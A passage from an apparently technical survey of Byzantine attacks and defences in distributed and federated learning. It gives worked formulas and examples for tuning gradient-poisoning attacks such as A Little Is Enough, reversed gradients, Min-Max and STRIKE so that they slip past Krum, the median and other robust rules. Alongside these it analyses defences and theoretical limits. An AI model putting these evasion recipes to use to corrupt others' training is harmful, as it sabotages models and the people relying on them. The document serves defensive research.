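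Plain averaging is still unsafe. Baruch and colleagues point out that attackers could have one member send a huge vector, in case the server has no defence, while the rest send the small shift. Attackers can also plant backdoors within the same small range. With $z=0.2$, Baruch's team planted one in an MNIST model and lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The published abstract of *A Little Is Enough* extends the result to CIFAR-100, a harder set of images with 100 classes, and reports that fewer than 25% of workers can cut accuracy by 50%. One NeurIPS reviewer criticised the logic, summarising the message as "outside their working hypothesis, mainstream defense mechanisms do not work". That is a fair comment on the theorems, since these experiments probably exceeded their limits on noise. It is less reassuring for anyone running a server, because ordinary training was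 noisy enough for the attack even on MNIST.

### Reversing the direction of the step

A shift of $z$ standard deviations pays no attention to where the gradient points. Attackers can also aim directly at the direction of the step. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, start from the observation that a bound on the distance between the server's result and the true gradient does not guarantee progress. What training needs is

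$$\langle \nabla f(x),\, F(g_1,\dots,g_n)\rangle \ge 0,$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is negative when two vectors point more than 90 degrees apart. A short gradient and a result that is fairly close to it can easily violate this condition. The attackers therefore send a reversed copy of the honest mean $\bar g$, scaled by a positive number $\epsilon$:

$$v = -\epsilon\, \bar g.$$

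The right scale depends on the defence. Against Krum, a small $\epsilon$ works best because it keeps the attackers close to the honest vectors. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers send $-0.1$. Each vector's Krum score is the sum of its squared distances to its four nearest neighbours. An attacker scores $0 + 0 + 0.1^2 + 0.12^2 = 0.0244$, and the best honest worker scores 0.0304. Krum selects the vector with the lowest score, so the server uses $-0.1$ and takes a step in the wrong direction.

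Against the median, a large $\epsilon$ works. Suppose the honest workers outnumber the attackers by one and the true gradient is positive. If all the attackers send very low values, the median is the smallest honest value. With honest values of $-0.1$, 0.1 and 0.3 and attackers at $-4$ and $-2$, the median is $-0.1$, although the honest mean is 0.1. The smallest of $n_h$ honest values is always at least $s/\sqrt{n_h-1}$ below their mean, where $s$ is their standard deviation, so the median is certain to be negative if the honest mean is smaller than $s/\sqrt{n_h-1}$. Xie and colleagues state this result with the standard deviation of the underlying distribution in place of $s$. That version fails for very skewed noise, because if honest values are never negative, the median under this attack isn't either, however large the variance.

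Xie and colleagues ran their experiments on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, of which 12 were attackers in the tests against the median and 11 in those against Krum. The median failed at both positive values of $\epsilon$ that they tried, 0.1 and 10, and training stalled even when the attackers sent only zeros. Krum failed at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but withstood the attack at 10. This explains why it survived a reversed gradient in Blanchard and colleagues' tests, where the attackers scaled the gradient up greatly. Xie and colleagues also prove a theorem about Krum, but at $\epsilon = 0.1$ it requires more than 880 honest workers. Their experiments had only 14, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Nearly half the workers were Byzantine, far more than in Baruch and colleagues' tests.

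The two attacks are closely related. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) puts both in one form, the honest mean plus a multiple of a chosen direction. The direction is the vector of standard deviations in one case and the reversed mean in the other. The calculation for Krum therefore carries over. A vector $-\epsilon\bar g$ lies at distance $(1+\epsilon)\|\bar g\|$ from the honest mean, so its bias size is

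$$z = \frac{(1+\epsilon)\,\|\bar g\|}{\sigma}.$$

In the example with 51 workers, Krum selects the reversed gradient whenever this is below about 1.36. If the gradient is half as long as $\sigma$, any $\epsilon$ up to 1.7 is small enough. Reversing the plain average takes an $\epsilon$ above 3.25, because the 12 attackers would have to outweigh 39 honest workers.

### Searching for the largest shift that fits

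Both recipes set the size of the shift by formula or guesswork. *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) introduced an attack that searches for the size instead. The attackers fix a direction $p$ and send $v = \bar g + \lambda p$, with $\lambda$ as large as the honest spread in that round allows. Two versions of the attack measure that spread differently.

In Min-Max, the attackers' vector may be no farther from any honest vector than the two most distant honest vectors are from each other:

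$$\max_i \|v-g_i\| \le \max_{i,j}\|g_i-g_j\|.$$

In Min-Sum, its squared distances to all the honest vectors may add up to no more than they do for the most outlying honest vector:

$$\sum_i \|v-g_i\|^2 \le \max_i \sum_j \|g_i-g_j\|^2.$$

The attackers start with a large $\lambda$, reduce it until the condition holds, and then close in on the largest value that satisfies it. They do not need to know which rule the server uses.

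In the idealised example with 39 honest workers, Min-Max requires $1+z^2 \le 2$, so $z$ can be at most 1. Min-Sum requires $39(1+z^2) \le 76$, so $z$ can be at most 0.97. The two limits are nearly equal because all honest vectors are equally far apart there. Real gradients are uneven, and a single pair of distant honest workers can raise the Min-Max limit considerably. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr accordingly find that Min-Max generally allows larger shifts, which suits attacks on rules that average many vectors, while the tighter Min-Sum gets past Krum and Bulyan more reliably.

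The table gives some of their results for CIFAR-10 with a network called AlexNet. Ten of the 50 workers were malicious and knew the honest gradients. The last three columns show the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Rule | Accuracy with no attack | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 20.5 | 27.8 | 30.8 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 33.8 | 35.5 | 44.5 |
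| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 |
| Median | 65.5% | 20.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 |

Much of the improvement probably comes from the size of the shift. For ten attackers among 50 workers, Baruch and colleagues' formula gives $z=0.47$ in the preprint version and 0.25 in the corrected one, although a value of about 1 would still fit within the honest spread. A shift that is too small can even help the server. On a dataset of shopping records, A Little Is Enough raised accuracy under Krum by 15.8 points, while Min-Max cut it from 62.1% to near zero.

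The direction matters as well. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried the reversed gradient, the reversed signs of the gradient, and the negative standard deviations, and each was best on some dataset. Attackers can find out which to use by simulating a small training run on their own data, because the ranking in the simulation matched the ranking in the real run.

### Hiding among skewed honest gradients

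In the Krum calculation above, all workers draw on the same data. When they don't, honest gradients can form a dense group on one side of their mean. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, observed this pattern on several image datasets and used it to build an attack called STRIKE.

A variation on the earlier Multi-Krum example shows why such a group is useful to an attacker. The honest workers' data differ, so 27 of them send 0 and 12 send $-1$, and the honest mean is again about $-0.31$. If the 12 attackers also send 0, instead of a number near 1, Multi-Krum with $m=39$ selects the 39 identical vectors, discards the 12 honest workers who sent $-1$, and returns 0. The update loses the honest gradient even though every attacker sent the same value as most honest workers.

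STRIKE does this for real gradients in two stages. To find the dense group, the attackers take the direction from the mean of the honest gradients to their coordinate-wise median, which usually leads towards the densest region, and pick the $n-2f$ honest gradients that lie farthest along it. They then place their own vectors at the group's mean and move them away from the overall honest mean, as far as they can without exceeding the largest distance between two members of the group. The group and the attackers together number $n-f$, exactly as many as the server expects to be honest, so the $f$ honest workers outside the group look like the attackers.

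Liu and colleagues compared STRIKE with six earlier attacks, including the four described above, against seven defences on three datasets. STRIKE produced the lowest average accuracy in all 21 combinations of defence and dataset. Its margin over the next strongest attack was often small on CIFAR-10, and was less than one point when the defence was the median. The margin was largest on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters in which workers hold different people's handwriting. Accuracy on FEMNIST with Multi-Krum was 22% under STRIKE and 62% under the next strongest attack.

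Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own defence, DnC, fared even worse on FEMNIST. It finds the direction in which the received vectors vary most and removes those farthest out along it. Accuracy was at least 75% under the earlier attacks but fell to 18% under STRIKE. A filter of this kind will make mistakes when honest workers' data are skewed, because the vectors farthest out may well come from the honest minority. STRIKE's advantage shrinks as workers' data become more alike, and Liu and colleagues expect limited results when the data are the same.

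### Clues other than distance

Within the same round, a server might also check properties of a gradient other than distance. Xu, Huang and colleagues propose SignGuard, a defence that counts the signs of a gradient's entries. It relies on a side effect of A Little Is Enough. In a typical network, the standard deviation $s_j$ of a parameter's gradient is larger than its mean $\mu_j$, so subtracting $z\,s_j$ from every entry turns many positive entries negative. The vector remains close to the honest ones, but its proportions of positive and negative entries change.

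This clue is strong because a model has so many parameters. If a million entries were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the share of positive ones would typically vary by only 0.05 percentage points from worker to worker. Real entries are not independent, so the share varies more, but a push of the same sign on every parameter could still change enough signs to show up in the count.

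In SignGuard, the server first discards vectors shorter than a tenth of the median length or longer than three times the median. It then takes a random 10% of the parameters, calculates each worker's shares of positive, negative and zero entries, and groups workers with similar shares. It keeps the largest group and averages the vectors that pass both tests, after shortening any longer than the median. The server does not need to know $f$.

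Xu and colleagues tested this with 50 workers, ten of them Byzantine, all drawing on the same data. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and ran the A Little Is Enough attack at $z=0.3$. SignGuard reached 92.93% accuracy, almost the same as with no attack. Multi-Krum reached 42.58%, the trimmed mean 43.76% and Bulyan 74.52%. Plain averaging, at 55.86%, again beat most of the robust rules. SignGuard kept 95% of the honest gradients and none of the malicious ones. SignGuard did about as well against Min-Max and Min-Sum.

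The Min-Max and Min-Sum tests were easier than they look because Xu and colleagues ran both attacks along the negative standard deviations, the same direction as in A Little Is Enough, so they left the same trace in the sign counts. A simpler attack, in which each malicious worker reverses its own gradient, was harder for SignGuard to detect. About half the entries in a ResNet-18 gradient are positive and half negative, so reversing them all hardly changes the proportions. SignGuard let through 39% of the malicious gradients and rejected 31% of the honest ones, and accuracy fell to 88.61%, below Multi-Krum's 92.36%. A version that also compares the directions of the gradients brought accuracy back to 92.48%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the plain version may miss attacks whose sign statistics resemble those of honest gradients.

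Instead of lowering every parameter by $z\,s_j$, an attacker who knows about the sign count could raise a random half of the parameters and lower the rest, using the same split every round. The shift has the same length, so the Krum calculation above does not change, but the positive and negative changes roughly cancel in the count. Experiments are needed to tell whether this does as much harm, since pushing all the weights of a network the same way may be especially damaging.

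Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024) refine sign counting in *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation*. They describe SignGuard's results as state of the art but criticise it for judging the model as a whole, since layers differ in the size and direction of their updates. Their method, LASA, keeps only the largest entries of each worker's update. For each layer, it then calculates the share of non-zero entries that are positive and leaves out workers whose share or update length is far from the median. This makes it harder to hide a shift in one layer behind the others, but an attacker could still balance the signs within each layer.

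Attacks have improved too. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) introduces Trapsetter, which lowers accuracy by a further 8–10% compared with other leading attacks, and warns against treating any existing defence as secure. Liu and colleagues tested STRIKE against seven defences, but not SignGuard, so it remains unclear whether SignGuard resists skewed gradients.

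SignGuard works within one round partly because Xu, Huang and colleagues assume that workers send their gradients anonymously to protect privacy. The server therefore cannot tell whether the worker who sent a suspicious gradient also sent one in the previous round.

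## Why small biases add up, and why a server without memory cannot remove them

In the ten-worker example, two attackers who send $-1$ lower the average from 1 to 0.6. This error of 0.4 is smaller than the typical sampling error from the honest workers, which is $\sqrt{8\cdot 4}/10 \approx 0.57$ in the same average. One round does little harm, but over many rounds the attackers' error adds up faster than the sampling error.

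### Noise partly cancels, a steady bias does not

Suppose each round adds an independent error of typical size $s$. The squares of independent errors add up, so the sum over $T$ rounds has a typical size of $s\sqrt{T}$. A bias $b$ that stays the same adds up to $bT$. With $s = 0.57$ and $b = 0.4$:

| Rounds | Accumulated noise | Accumulated bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 40 |
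| 10,000 | 57 | 4,000 |

The bias draws level with the noise after two rounds. Attackers who shift the average by only 0.04 need 200 rounds to draw level.

In training, the gradient usually limits how far a constant bias can move the parameter. Suppose the loss in the example is $0.1x^2$, which has its minimum at 0. Its gradient is $0.2x$, which is 1 at the starting point $x=5$. If the two attackers always send the honest mean minus 2, the average is $0.2x - 0.4$ plus noise. The parameter falls from 5 as it would in normal training, but it settles around 2, where $0.2x = 0.4$. The server is in effect minimising $0.1x^2 - 0.4x$ instead of the true loss. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) describes the result of such accumulated errors as a skewed objective. If the server used Krum and adopted the attackers' number every round, the bias would be 2 and the parameter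 would settle at 10, farther from the minimum than where it started.

A smaller learning rate doesn't help. In the example, sampling noise makes the parameter wander by about 0.28 around its resting point. Cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.025 halves the wandering, but the resting point is still 2. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, prove a general version of this for losses that are $\mu$-strongly convex, which means that for all $x$ and $y$

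$$f(y) \ge f(x) + \langle \nabla f(x),\, y-x\rangle + \frac{\mu}{2}\|y-x\|^2.$$

The constant $\mu$ is the least curvature the loss has anywhere, and it is 0.2 in the example. After many rounds with a bias of length at most $b$, the loss exceeds its minimum by at most about

$$\frac{b^2}{2\mu} + \frac{\gamma L s^2}{2\mu},$$

where $L$ is the greatest curvature. The learning rate $\gamma$ appears only in the noise term. The bias term is $0.16/0.4 = 0.4$ in the example, exactly the loss at $x=2$. Neural networks are not strongly convex, but for smooth losses in general, Ajalloeian and Stich obtain a similar limit on the average squared gradient, and $b^2$ remains in it however long training runs.

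A bias that shrinks along with the gradient is much less harmful. If its length stays below a fixed fraction of the gradient's, training still reaches the minimum, only more slowly. Under plain averaging with 12 attackers among 51 workers, the bias meets this condition when the attackers send the reversed gradient scaled by less than 3.25. A shift measured in units of $\sigma$ usually does not shrink with the gradient, because sampling noise persists near the minimum and the attackers can keep hiding in it.

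Some losses have gradients too small to stop the drift. In Ajalloeian and Stich's example, the loss equals $|x|$ outside the interval from $-1$ to 1, and its slope never exceeds 1. A bias of $-2$ outweighs that slope everywhere, so the parameter grows forever at any learning rate.

### Methods that ignore who sent what

To remove a steady bias, the server has to notice that it keeps coming from the same workers. Many defences cannot do this because they are permutation invariant: if someone shuffled the workers' labels in every round, the trained model would be the same. Write ALG for a whole training method, which turns all the vectors received over $T$ rounds into a final model. For every choice of permutations $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$, one for each round, a permutation-invariant method satisfies

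$$\mathrm{ALG}\big(\{g_{1,t},\dots,g_{n,t}\}_{t\le T}\big) = \mathrm{ALG}\big(\{g_{\pi_t(1),t},\dots,g_{\pi_t(n),t}\}_{t\le T}\big).$$

The mean, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all have this property, as do Krum and Bulyan except in how they break ties. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that every method without memory must have it, which is slightly too broad. A server that always copied worker 1 would need no memory, but its output would depend on how the workers were numbered, and it would have no defence if worker 1 were Byzantine.

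Memory doesn't help either if the server keeps only its own past updates. Averaging them leaves the method permutation invariant, because they don't record which worker sent which vector. Centred clipping, a rule from Karimireddy and colleagues' 2021 paper, is also permutation invariant. It starts from the previous round's update and limits how far any one vector can pull the new update away from it. To avoid permutation invariance, a method has to link each worker's vectors across rounds.

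### Two worlds that look the same

Karimireddy and colleagues proved in 2021 that permutation-invariant methods cannot guarantee convergence to the minimum. For any such method there is a $\mu$-strongly convex problem, with sampling noise of at most $\sigma^2$ and a Byzantine fraction of at most $\delta$, on which its output $\hat{x}$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\hat{x})] - f(x^\star) \ge c\,\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

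Here $x^\star$ is the minimum and $c$ is a fixed positive constant. More rounds do not lower this floor.

The proof constructs two situations that produce the same messages but have different minima. Suppose there are 51 workers, with $\sigma = 2$ and $\mu = 0.2$. In the first situation, all the workers are honest. Each worker's batch usually gives the gradient $0.2x$, but with probability $2/51$ it contains rare data and gives $0.2x - 10.1$. The true gradient is the mean over batches, about $0.2x - 0.4$.

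In the attacked world, the 39 honest workers always send the true gradient, $0.2x$. The 12 attackers imitate the rare batches. Each round they draw a random number with the same distribution as the number of low values in the all-honest world. That many attackers send $0.2x - 10.1$, and the rest send $0.2x$.

| | All-honest world | Attacked world |
|---|---|---|
| Low values per round | two on average | two on average |
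| Who sends them | any of the 51 workers | only the 12 attackers |
| True gradient | $0.2x - 0.4$ | $0.2x$ |
| Minimum | about 2 | 0 |

Without labels, the server receives the same kind of list in both worlds, and more rounds only add more such lists. In both worlds, a server that takes the median ignores the low values and ends at 0, while one that averages ends near 2. Each ends at or near the correct value in one world and has an excess loss of about 0.4 in the other. A server that ends at 1, as a compromise, has an excess loss of about 0.1 in both.

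In general, the low value has probability $p = \delta/6$ and lies $\sigma/\sqrt{p}$ below the usual one. The true gradients of the two worlds then differ by

$$\sigma\sqrt{p} = \sigma\sqrt{\delta/6} \approx 0.41\,\sqrt{\delta}\,\sigma,$$

and the minima are $\sigma\sqrt{p}/\mu$ apart. Halfway between them, the excess loss is $\delta\sigma^2/(48\mu)$. Karimireddy and colleagues' appendix has $\delta\sigma^2/(6\mu)$, which leaves out the possibility of compromise, but the order of magnitude is the same.

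The attackers also copy the random fluctuations in the number of low values. If they all sent the low value every round, the server would receive exactly 12 low values each time, and it could tell from the constant count that something was wrong, even without labels. Copying them works only if the random count never exceeds the number of attackers, which is why $p$ is a sixth of $\delta$.

To make sure of this over $t$ rounds, the theorem requires

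$$\delta n \ge 4(1+\ln t).$$

Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, summarise this condition as requiring the number of attackers to grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Under a literal reading, 12 attackers are enough for only seven rounds, and 3,000 rounds would need 37. But the condition is very cautious. The chance of more than 12 low values in any of 3,000 rounds, calculated directly from the binomial distribution, is below one in 5,000, so the example works for a training run of realistic length.

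### Counting by worker

Labels make the two worlds easy to tell apart. Over 1,000 rounds in the all-honest world, every worker sends the low value about 39 times, give or take six. In the attacked world, 39 workers never send it, and the other 12 send it about 167 times each on average. The attackers can divide the low values differently among themselves, but they cannot send fewer in total without reducing the bias. Even 100 rounds are enough to tell the worlds apart, because by then only about one worker in the all-honest world would have sent no low value, compared with 39 in the attacked world.

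Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues had already described the same contrast for the attack in *A Little Is Enough* in their 2020 paper, *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*. If the server adds up each worker's gradients, they write, an attacker's total drifts away from the honest median in proportion to $T$, while honest totals spread only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. They suggested that a defence may need such a history, and Karimireddy and colleagues later proved that permutation-invariant methods do. Both arguments assume that the same workers stay Byzantine throughout.

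### The limit within a single round

With only one round, the server has no history to count over, and no rule can avoid some error. Let $\rho^2$ be the largest expected squared distance between two honest vectors, which is $2\sigma^2$ when all workers draw on the same data. Karimireddy and colleagues show that any rule has an expected squared error of at least order $\delta\rho^2$ in the worst case.

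The proof again uses a rare value, and it compares two cases. In the first, honest workers send $\rho/\sqrt{\delta}$ with probability $\delta/2$ and 0 otherwise, so the true mean is $\rho\sqrt{\delta}/2$. In the second, all honest workers send 0 and attackers supply the other values, so the true mean is 0. The server cannot tell the two cases apart, and an answer halfway between the two means has a squared error of $\delta\rho^2/16$ in both. The printed theorem gives the limit as $\delta\rho^2$, without the factor of 1/16, which is more than its proof supports.

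Adding workers does not change this limit if the fraction of attackers stays the same. Without attackers, ten times as many workers would cut the squared error of the average to a tenth.

Attackers can repeat such an error in every round. Dorfman and colleagues put the bias that attackers can add each time at order $\sigma\sqrt{\delta}$, which is enough to keep training some distance from the minimum.

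### Tests on images

Karimireddy and colleagues also tested rules that keep no memory of individual workers on CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-20, a small image network, with 25 workers and batches of 32 images, and attacked it with *A Little Is Enough*. All the robust rules, including centred clipping, ended with much lower accuracy than plain averaging reached with no attackers. In conference slides, they put the drop at 20–60%, although the slides label the experiment as MNIST.

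The paper reports five attackers in its main text but eleven in its appendix. Eleven is probably right, because the appendix also reports a shift of $z \approx 1.06$, which is what the corrected attack formula gives for eleven attackers among 25 workers. For five attackers, the formula gives only 0.25. Eleven is 44% of the workers, more than twice the fraction in Baruch and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, so the size of the drop partly reflects the number of attackers.

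In 2026, Ruan and colleagues separated the effect of sampling noise from that of differences between workers' data, using 17 honest workers and no attackers. When the workers had similar data and used batches of a single MNIST image, robust rules without memory did much worse than plain averaging, but the gap nearly closed when the workers sent momentum. When the workers had very different data and used batches of 64 images, there was also a gap, but momentum barely changed it. This supports the view that memory helps by cancelling sampling noise.

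### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem guarantees that every permutation-invariant method fails on some problem, not that it fails on every problem. The median, for example, reaches the exact minimum in the attacked world above and goes wrong only in the all-honest world. Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, also interpret the result this way, but they mistakenly connect it with differences between workers' data. In each world, all honest workers draw from one distribution. *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (2023) correctly states that the failure occurs even when $\zeta = 0$.

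The theorem proves an error floor, which grows without limit only as $\mu$ approaches zero. It does not show that training collapses, although Karimireddy and colleagues write of eventual divergence in their introduction. The floor may be modest. In the example, the compromise leaves an excess loss of about 0.1, compared with 2.5 at the starting point in the attacked world. The large drops on CIFAR-10 are therefore separate evidence of harm, since their size could not have been predicted from the theorem alone.

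A weak aggregation rule may have a higher error floor. Ruan and colleagues show that, without momentum, the best possible guarantee based only on a rule's robustness coefficient $R$ leaves an error of order $R\sigma^2/\mu$. For 51 workers and 12 attackers, $R$ is at least 0.44, while $\delta$ is 0.24. Their proof uses an artificial rule that is given the honest mean and returns a point as far from it as $R$ allows, so Krum or the median may do better in practice.

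Islamov and colleagues list several ways to reduce the problem, including averaging workers' vectors in random groups and averaging each vector with its nearest neighbours. Both can make a rule more accurate within a round, but neither uses the labels, so the theorem still applies to a server that relies on them alone.

The floor is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so a server without memory can also lower it by having workers use larger batches, which reduce the noise. However, Dorfman and colleagues calculate that the batch size would have to grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, each worker in a run of 3,000 rounds would then have to calculate nine million gradients instead of 3,000.

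Variance reduction takes less computation. *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers* (Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which workers occasionally compute a gradient on all their data, and in between estimate only how it has changed since the last step. The noise shrinks as the steps get smaller, so a permutation-invariant method can converge without contradicting the theorem, which assumes noise that never fades. In the all-honest world, workers using all their data would each send about $0.2x - 0.4$, and the server could distinguish the two worlds in a single round. The method requires each worker to have a fixed dataset that it can process in full from time to time.

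## Why averaging over rounds should expose a steady bias

With variance reduction, workers compute less noisy gradients, which makes attacks harder to hide. The server can also remove much of the noise from gradients it already has by averaging each worker's gradients over several rounds. The workshop paper *Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning via Gradient Memorization* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) proposed this under the name Average of Gradients. The server looks for attackers in these averages, which vary less among honest workers than single-round gradients do. The paper supports the method with a theoretical analysis and experiments on several real-world datasets. The basic argument is short when all workers draw on the same data.

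### The noise shrinks and the bias stays

In round $t$, honest worker $i$ sends the true gradient plus an error, $g_{i,t} = \nabla f(x_t) + e_{i,t}$. Its average over $K$ rounds is

$$\bar g_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \nabla f(x_t) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} e_{i,t}.$$

The first sum is the same for every honest worker, because the server sends them all the same parameters in each round. It therefore cancels when the server subtracts one honest worker's average from another's, however far the model has moved over those rounds. This holds even if attackers caused the movement, because all honest workers still compute their next gradients at the same parameters.

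That leaves the errors. Each new batch brings an error that is zero on average, whatever happened in earlier rounds, so the cross terms in the square vanish and

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} e_{i,t}\Big\|^2 = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\,\|e_{i,t}\|^2 \le \frac{\sigma^2}{K}.$$

If an attacker sends the honest mean shifted by $z\sigma$ in the same direction every round, its average over $K$ rounds is also off by $z\sigma$. An honest worker's average is typically off by only $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$, so averaging increases the ratio of the attacker's deviation to the typical honest error from $z$ to $z\sqrt{K}$.

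In the ten-worker example, where $\sigma = 2$, the two attackers go unnoticed in a single round by sending the honest mean minus 2. After 25 rounds, a typical honest worker's average is within about 0.4 of the average true gradient, and the attackers' averages are 2 below it, five times as far.

The cancellation only works if the server compares workers over the same rounds. In the example, normal training shrinks the true gradient by 2% a round, so an honest worker who missed the early rounds would have a lower average than the others.

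### Krum applied to averages

Take the earlier example of 51 workers, 12 of them attackers, and let the server run Krum on the $K$-round averages. The expected squared distances become

- $2\sigma^2/K$ between two honest averages;
- $(z^2 + 1/K)\,\sigma^2$ between an attacker's average and an honest one;
- 0 between two attackers' averages.

As in the one-round calculation, an attacker's score covers 11 other attackers and 26 honest workers, so it is $26\,(z^2+1/K)\,\sigma^2$. An honest worker's score is $74\sigma^2/K$ once $z$ exceeds $1/\sqrt{K}$. The attacker has the lower score only while

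$$26\,(Kz^2+1) < 74, \qquad\text{or}\qquad z < \frac{1.36}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

The limit starts higher with 24 attackers but shrinks at the same rate.

| Window $K$ | Limit on $z$ with 12 attackers | Limit on $z$ with 24 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 4.90 |
| 25 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

A bias of 0.3 is well below the one-round limit. With 12 attackers, Krum stops selecting it once the average covers 21 rounds, but with 24 attackers the average must cover 267. If the attackers have to estimate the honest mean from their own 12 gradients, their estimation error also averages out, and the limit over $K$ rounds is $1.33/\sqrt{K}$.

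Averaging over rounds also helps other aggregation rules, such as taking the median of each parameter. With 12 attackers among 51 workers, this median stays within about 0.4 honest standard deviations of the honest mean, whatever the attackers send. Averaging over 25 rounds reduces that standard deviation to a fifth, which reduces the largest bias the attackers can cause by the same factor. It doesn't help a plain mean across workers, which shifts by 12/51 of the attackers' shift however small the noise is.

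Attackers can always hide some bias. If they know the window, they can set $z$ just below $1.36/\sqrt{K}$, and the server has to quadruple the window to halve that limit. Because the excess loss from a steady bias is proportional to the square of the bias, quadrupling the window cuts the worst excess loss to a quarter.

If the window covers all $T$ rounds, attackers below the limit can push by at most $1.36\,\sigma\sqrt{T}$ in total, which is of the same order as one honest worker's accumulated noise. Allen-Zhu and colleagues get a similar limit by keeping a running sum for each worker.

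### Judging by the averages or updating with them

The server can use the averages just to decide which workers to trust, then update the model with those workers' latest gradients. Chen and colleagues' framework fits this use because it detects attacks. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022) also uses past gradients to look for malicious workers. It argues that rules such as Krum tolerate these workers without separating them from normal ones, so harm may build up over time.

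Suppose the server ranks the 51 workers by the Krum scores of their 25-round averages, discards the worst 12 and averages the latest gradients of the other 39. If the 12 attackers use $z = 0.3$, the server discards them all and the update contains no bias. If they use $z = 0.27$, they all pass, but they supply only 12 of the 39 gradients, so the bias in the update is about $0.08\sigma$. If the server ranked workers on a single round instead, the attackers could all pass with $z$ just below 1.36, and the bias would be about $0.42\sigma$.

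This approach keeps the updates fresh, but the server has to wait until it has enough rounds to judge by. It also has to check the latest vectors separately, because a worker with a good record could suddenly send a very large one.

A sliding window also takes memory, since the server must store each worker's last $K$ vectors to know which one to drop. For 51 workers, 25 rounds and a million four-byte parameters, that is 5.1 gigabytes. With a billion parameters, it is 5.1 terabytes. Averaging in separate blocks of $K$ rounds needs only one running total per worker, but the server can judge workers only at the end of each block.

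The other use is to apply the aggregation rule to the averages themselves and update the model with the result. This reduces both the noise from honest workers in the update and the attackers' room to hide. In the ten-worker example, the noise is four times the squared gradient, while Krum's 2026 guarantee requires it to be at most about an eighth of the squared gradient. A window of 32 rounds would bring the noise down to that level if the true gradient stayed at 1.

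But the true gradient changes as the model moves, and an average includes gradients from earlier models. If the gradient shrinks by 2% a round, its average over the last 25 rounds is 29% larger than its current value, and its average over the last 100 rounds is 3.2 times its current value. If the parameter passes the minimum, a long average can keep pointing in the old direction for some time.

Tao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails*, include this cost in their analysis of worker momentum. In their method every step has length $\eta$, so the gradient changes by at most $\eta L$ per round, where $L$ is the greatest curvature. The staleness then adds at most

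$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,\eta L$$

to the error. For an equally weighted window the same reasoning gives $\frac{K-1}{2}\,\eta L$, because the gradients in it are on average $(K-1)/2$ rounds old. Momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ has the same bound as a window of 19 rounds.

A longer window thus reduces the noise and increases the staleness. Taking a worker's average as an estimate of the current gradient, the two together are at most about

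$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{K}} + \frac{K-1}{2}\,\eta L,$$

which is smallest at $K = (\sigma/\eta L)^{2/3}$. At the start of the ten-worker example the parameter moves by 0.1 a round and the curvature is 0.2, so the gradient changes by 0.02 a round and the best window is about 22 rounds. Smaller steps allow a longer window, but training then needs more rounds to cover the same distance.

This approach is still used despite the staleness. *DP-BREM* (Gu, Li and Xiong, 2025) combines worker momentum with differential privacy, a formal limit on how much the training reveals about any one person's data.

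### Larger batches instead

Batches $K$ times as large give the same variance, $\sigma^2/K$, and every gradient comes from the current model. The server does not need to remember who sent what, and attackers gain nothing by changing identity between rounds. But each update takes $K$ times as much computation, so with a fixed amount of computation, batches 25 times as large would cut a run of 3,000 updates to 120.

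Yang, Shi and Li (2024) measured this trade-off in *On the Effect of Batch Size in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with eight workers and attacked it with *A Little Is Enough*. Every run made 160 passes over the data, so the number of updates fell from about 31,000 at a batch size of 32 to about 2,000 at 512. The table gives the final accuracy for two of the four rules they tested.

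| Batch per worker | Krum, no attack | Krum, 3 attackers | Median, no attack | Median, 3 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 91.08% | 38.55% | 92.30% | 33.11% |
| 64 | 89.98% | 54.15% | 91.79% | 55.66% |
| 128 | 89.71% | 55.98% | 90.43% | 66.38% |
| 256 | 89.15% | 59.28% | 89.84% | 82.47% |
| 512 | 86.15% | 83.42% | 87.27% | 83.25% |
| 1,024 | 84.97% | 83.45% | 84.06% | 80.94% |

Without attackers, the smallest batch size was best for every aggregation rule. With three attackers, batch sizes of 256 or more were best, and accuracy under Krum more than doubled when the batch size rose from 32 to 512. The workers already sent momentum with $\beta = 0.9$, which averages gradients over roughly ten rounds, so that much averaging was not enough at the smaller batch sizes.

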